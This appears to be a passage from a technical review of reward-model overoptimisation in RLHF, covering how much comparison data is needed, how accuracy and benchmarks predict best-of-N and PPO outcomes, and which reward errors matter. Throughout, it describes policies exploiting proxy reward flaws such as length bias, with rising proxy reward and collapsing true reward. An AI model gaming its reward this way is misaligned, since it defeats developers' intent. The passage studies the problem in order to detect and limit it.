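The fits also explain little about why the gain grows this way. In the idealised model, a policy gains nothing from responses outside the comparisons, but every test response in the experiment was outside them. The whole gain therefore came from the proxies' ability to generalise, which the theory represents only by a single number, p.

The rule for D is also untested. The fits describe the height of the peak, but a developer needs to know the D at which it occurs. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using gold rewards on the test prompts, and a developer wouldn't have those rewards. Tilting only reweights responses that the starting policy has already written, so it can't reproduce a policy that drifts towards unfamiliar responses during training.

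### Why backtests need less data

The minimum backtest length grows only with ln N. In the idealised model, a policy can use a divergence of D only if M is at least (e^D − 1)/(2p), so the comparisons needed grow in proportion to e^D. For best-of-N, that means in proportion to N itself:

| N | Minimum backtest length for a Sharpe ratio of 1 | Minimum comparisons, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 years | 18 |
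| 10,000 | 14.8 years | 1,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 years | 184,000 |

The two columns measure slightly different things. The backtest length keeps the expected best result of unskilled strategies down to a chosen level, while the number of comparisons is the minimum that could make a search of that size worthwhile. But this doesn't explain away the difference in growth. One day of prices is enough to calculate that day's return for every strategy, so a researcher can double the number of strategies without collecting more data. A comparison gives information about only two responses, and someone has to label it.

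Generalisation between responses can remove most of this difference. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of k features, such as accuracy and clarity. Each comparison then helps to estimate the weights, which apply to all responses. If the error in each score after M comparisons is roughly normal with a standard deviation of √(k/M), optimisation by D nats can raise the average error by at most √(2Dk/M). With 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, that limit is 0.4 at 8 nats. Keeping it at 0.4 at 16 nats would take twice as many comparisons, rather than about 3,000 times as many as in the idealised model. The number of comparisons needed to keep the limit fixed would then grow in proportion to D, and so roughly with ln N, as for a backtest.

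But generalisation can also make true reward fall. For example, a reward model that gives too much weight to length overrates every long response. More data of the same kind would correct this only if the weight was wrong by chance. According to earlier work that Aouad and colleagues cite, a policy optimised against the plain estimate can fail even when the true reward is a weighted sum. A policy optimised against a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the comparisons cover the right responses.

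A developer therefore can't set a safe limit from the number of comparisons alone. They also need to know how well the reward model generalises, and most developers try to find out by testing its accuracy.

### What accuracy would predict in a simple case

If true rewards and errors are independent and normal, a reward model's accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons it ranks correctly, determines the result of best-of-N completely. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, calculated the relationship numerically, but it has a simple form. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward, then

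accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and the gain in true reward is ρ × m(N) standard deviations. Accuracies of 65%, 75% and 85% give gains of 1.14, 1.77 and 2.23 in best-of-100. The true reward would never fall, so in this case accuracy would show how much a developer could gain, and no limit on N would be necessary.

Real reward models don't follow this pattern closely. Wen and colleagues trained ten of them on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then used each as the gold model with the other nine as proxies. A proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the share of the possible gain that best-of-N achieved, and 0.61 with the share achieved by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Proxies with similar accuracy often gave different results. The true reward hardly fell with one gold model, but fell for nearly every proxy with another.

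Reversed labels are also an artificial source of error, and they make the reward models easier to rank. Two commercial reward models with the same accuracy may make different kinds of errors.

### Benchmarks and human votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine popular reward models to choose training data for nine copies of one language model. They then collected 12,190 votes from users who compared the copies' answers without knowing which model was which. Accuracy on human preferences best predicted the votes, and their benchmark correlated with the votes at 0.77. Scoring each reward model on its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. Among these nine reward models, scores on the older RewardBench benchmark correlated negatively with the votes.

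Nine models are too few for much confidence, since the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The winner's curse also applies, because Frick and colleagues compared seven measures in seven categories on the human preference data alone. With nine models, the best of 49 independent measures with no predictive power would on average reach a correlation of about 0.7 by luck. Their measures overlap heavily, so luck probably contributed less than that, but a test on new reward models would be more convincing.

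Frick and colleagues trained the copies with direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of response pairs. The policy doesn't write new responses for the reward model to score during training, so the experiment provides little evidence about overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

### Good predictions for best-of-N, poor ones for reinforcement learning

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark in which most questions have one correct response and three wrong ones. Across 113 reward models, scores on it had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 performance on seven other sets of tasks. This is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts performance in small searches, but a reward model that works at 16 samples can still fail at 1,000.

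Benchmark scores predicted the results of PPO less well. Malik and colleagues trained one policy against 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores went with worse policies, but any score between 49.8 and 68.5 gave about the same result, as long as the reward model suited the policy. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO, so some of the reward models with the highest scores produced poor policies. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a good reward model instead of using the model itself.

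They also reported only the best checkpoint of each policy. That is reasonable for comparing how good each policy can get, but it hides any later fall in performance, so the results can't show whether a high benchmark score delays overoptimisation.

Other studies also found that good scores don't guarantee a good policy:

- Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, report that existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of optimised policies.
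- *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that write out their judgements and have similar benchmark scores. A policy trained against one kept improving, while a policy trained against the other collapsed, although its reward rose steadily.
- In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well in best-of-N, but two of them led to a rapid decline under PPO. Even a direct test of best-of-N may therefore fail to predict reinforcement learning.

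*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. It reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

### Why some errors matter more than others

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain part of the weak correlation by looking at how reinforcement learning moves probability between responses. In a simple version of their model, each response has a number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. The logit grows at a rate of

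probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

An error on a very unlikely response therefore has little effect at first. A wrong score below the policy's average score is usually harmless too, because training makes that response less likely.

Some reward model errors even help the policy learn the best response. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so the mediocre response's logit initially grows 89 times as fast as the best one's. The policy may then produce almost only the mediocre response for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the policy learns the best response without this delay.

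Shang and colleagues adjusted reward model accuracy to ignore mistakes in which every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They then trained four small language models against 13 reward models, with a separate reward model as the gold standard. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations remained below 0.4, and some were negative. The adjustment mainly concerns how fast true reward rises, so it may not help predict when true reward will start to fall.

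### Accuracy among the best responses

Stronger optimisation makes accuracy among the best responses more important. In the formula by Zhang and colleagues, a reward model that ranks the best 40% of responses correctly leads to nearly the best possible policy, even if it misjudges all the rest. Their experiments with checklists allow a partial test. They refined the checklists using different example responses, then measured accuracy on pairs from a weaker and a stronger model, and the win rate of the trained policy on general prompts:

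| Examples used to refine the checklists | Accuracy, weaker model's pairs | Accuracy, stronger model's pairs | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 40.3% | 31.3% |
| One pair of good responses | 67.9% | 42.2% | 33.5% |
| One pair of excellent responses | 66.7% | 45.8% | 36.8% |
| Four pairs of excellent responses | 68.9% | 49.2% | 38.7% |
| Four varied pairs of excellent responses | 69.8% | 47.9% | 39.7% |

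In the second and third rows, which are the most informative, excellent examples gave lower accuracy than good examples on the weaker model's pairs, but higher accuracy on the stronger model's pairs and a better policy. But in the last two rows, the best policy came from the checklists with slightly lower accuracy on the stronger model's pairs. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so five sets of checklists are too few to settle whether accuracy on the stronger model's pairs predicts how good the policy will be.

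Wen and colleagues found that the most useful test pairs depend on the optimisation method. For PPO, accuracy predicted the result best when the preferred response ranked high and the rejected one was average. For best-of-N, pairs of an average and a poor response were more useful. The audit by Gui and colleagues, which checked the four highest-scoring of 32 responses, predicted failures barely better than ordinary accuracy.

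These results don't contradict the theory, because a search over few samples depends on a wide range of responses. Ordinary test pairs are much less informative about larger searches. Two responses drawn at random from the starting policy are both among its best 1% only once in 10,000 pairs, so a benchmark of that size would contain about one comparison of the kind often needed in best-of-100. To measure accuracy on such comparisons, the developer has to generate many responses to each prompt and have people compare the ones the reward model ranks highest.
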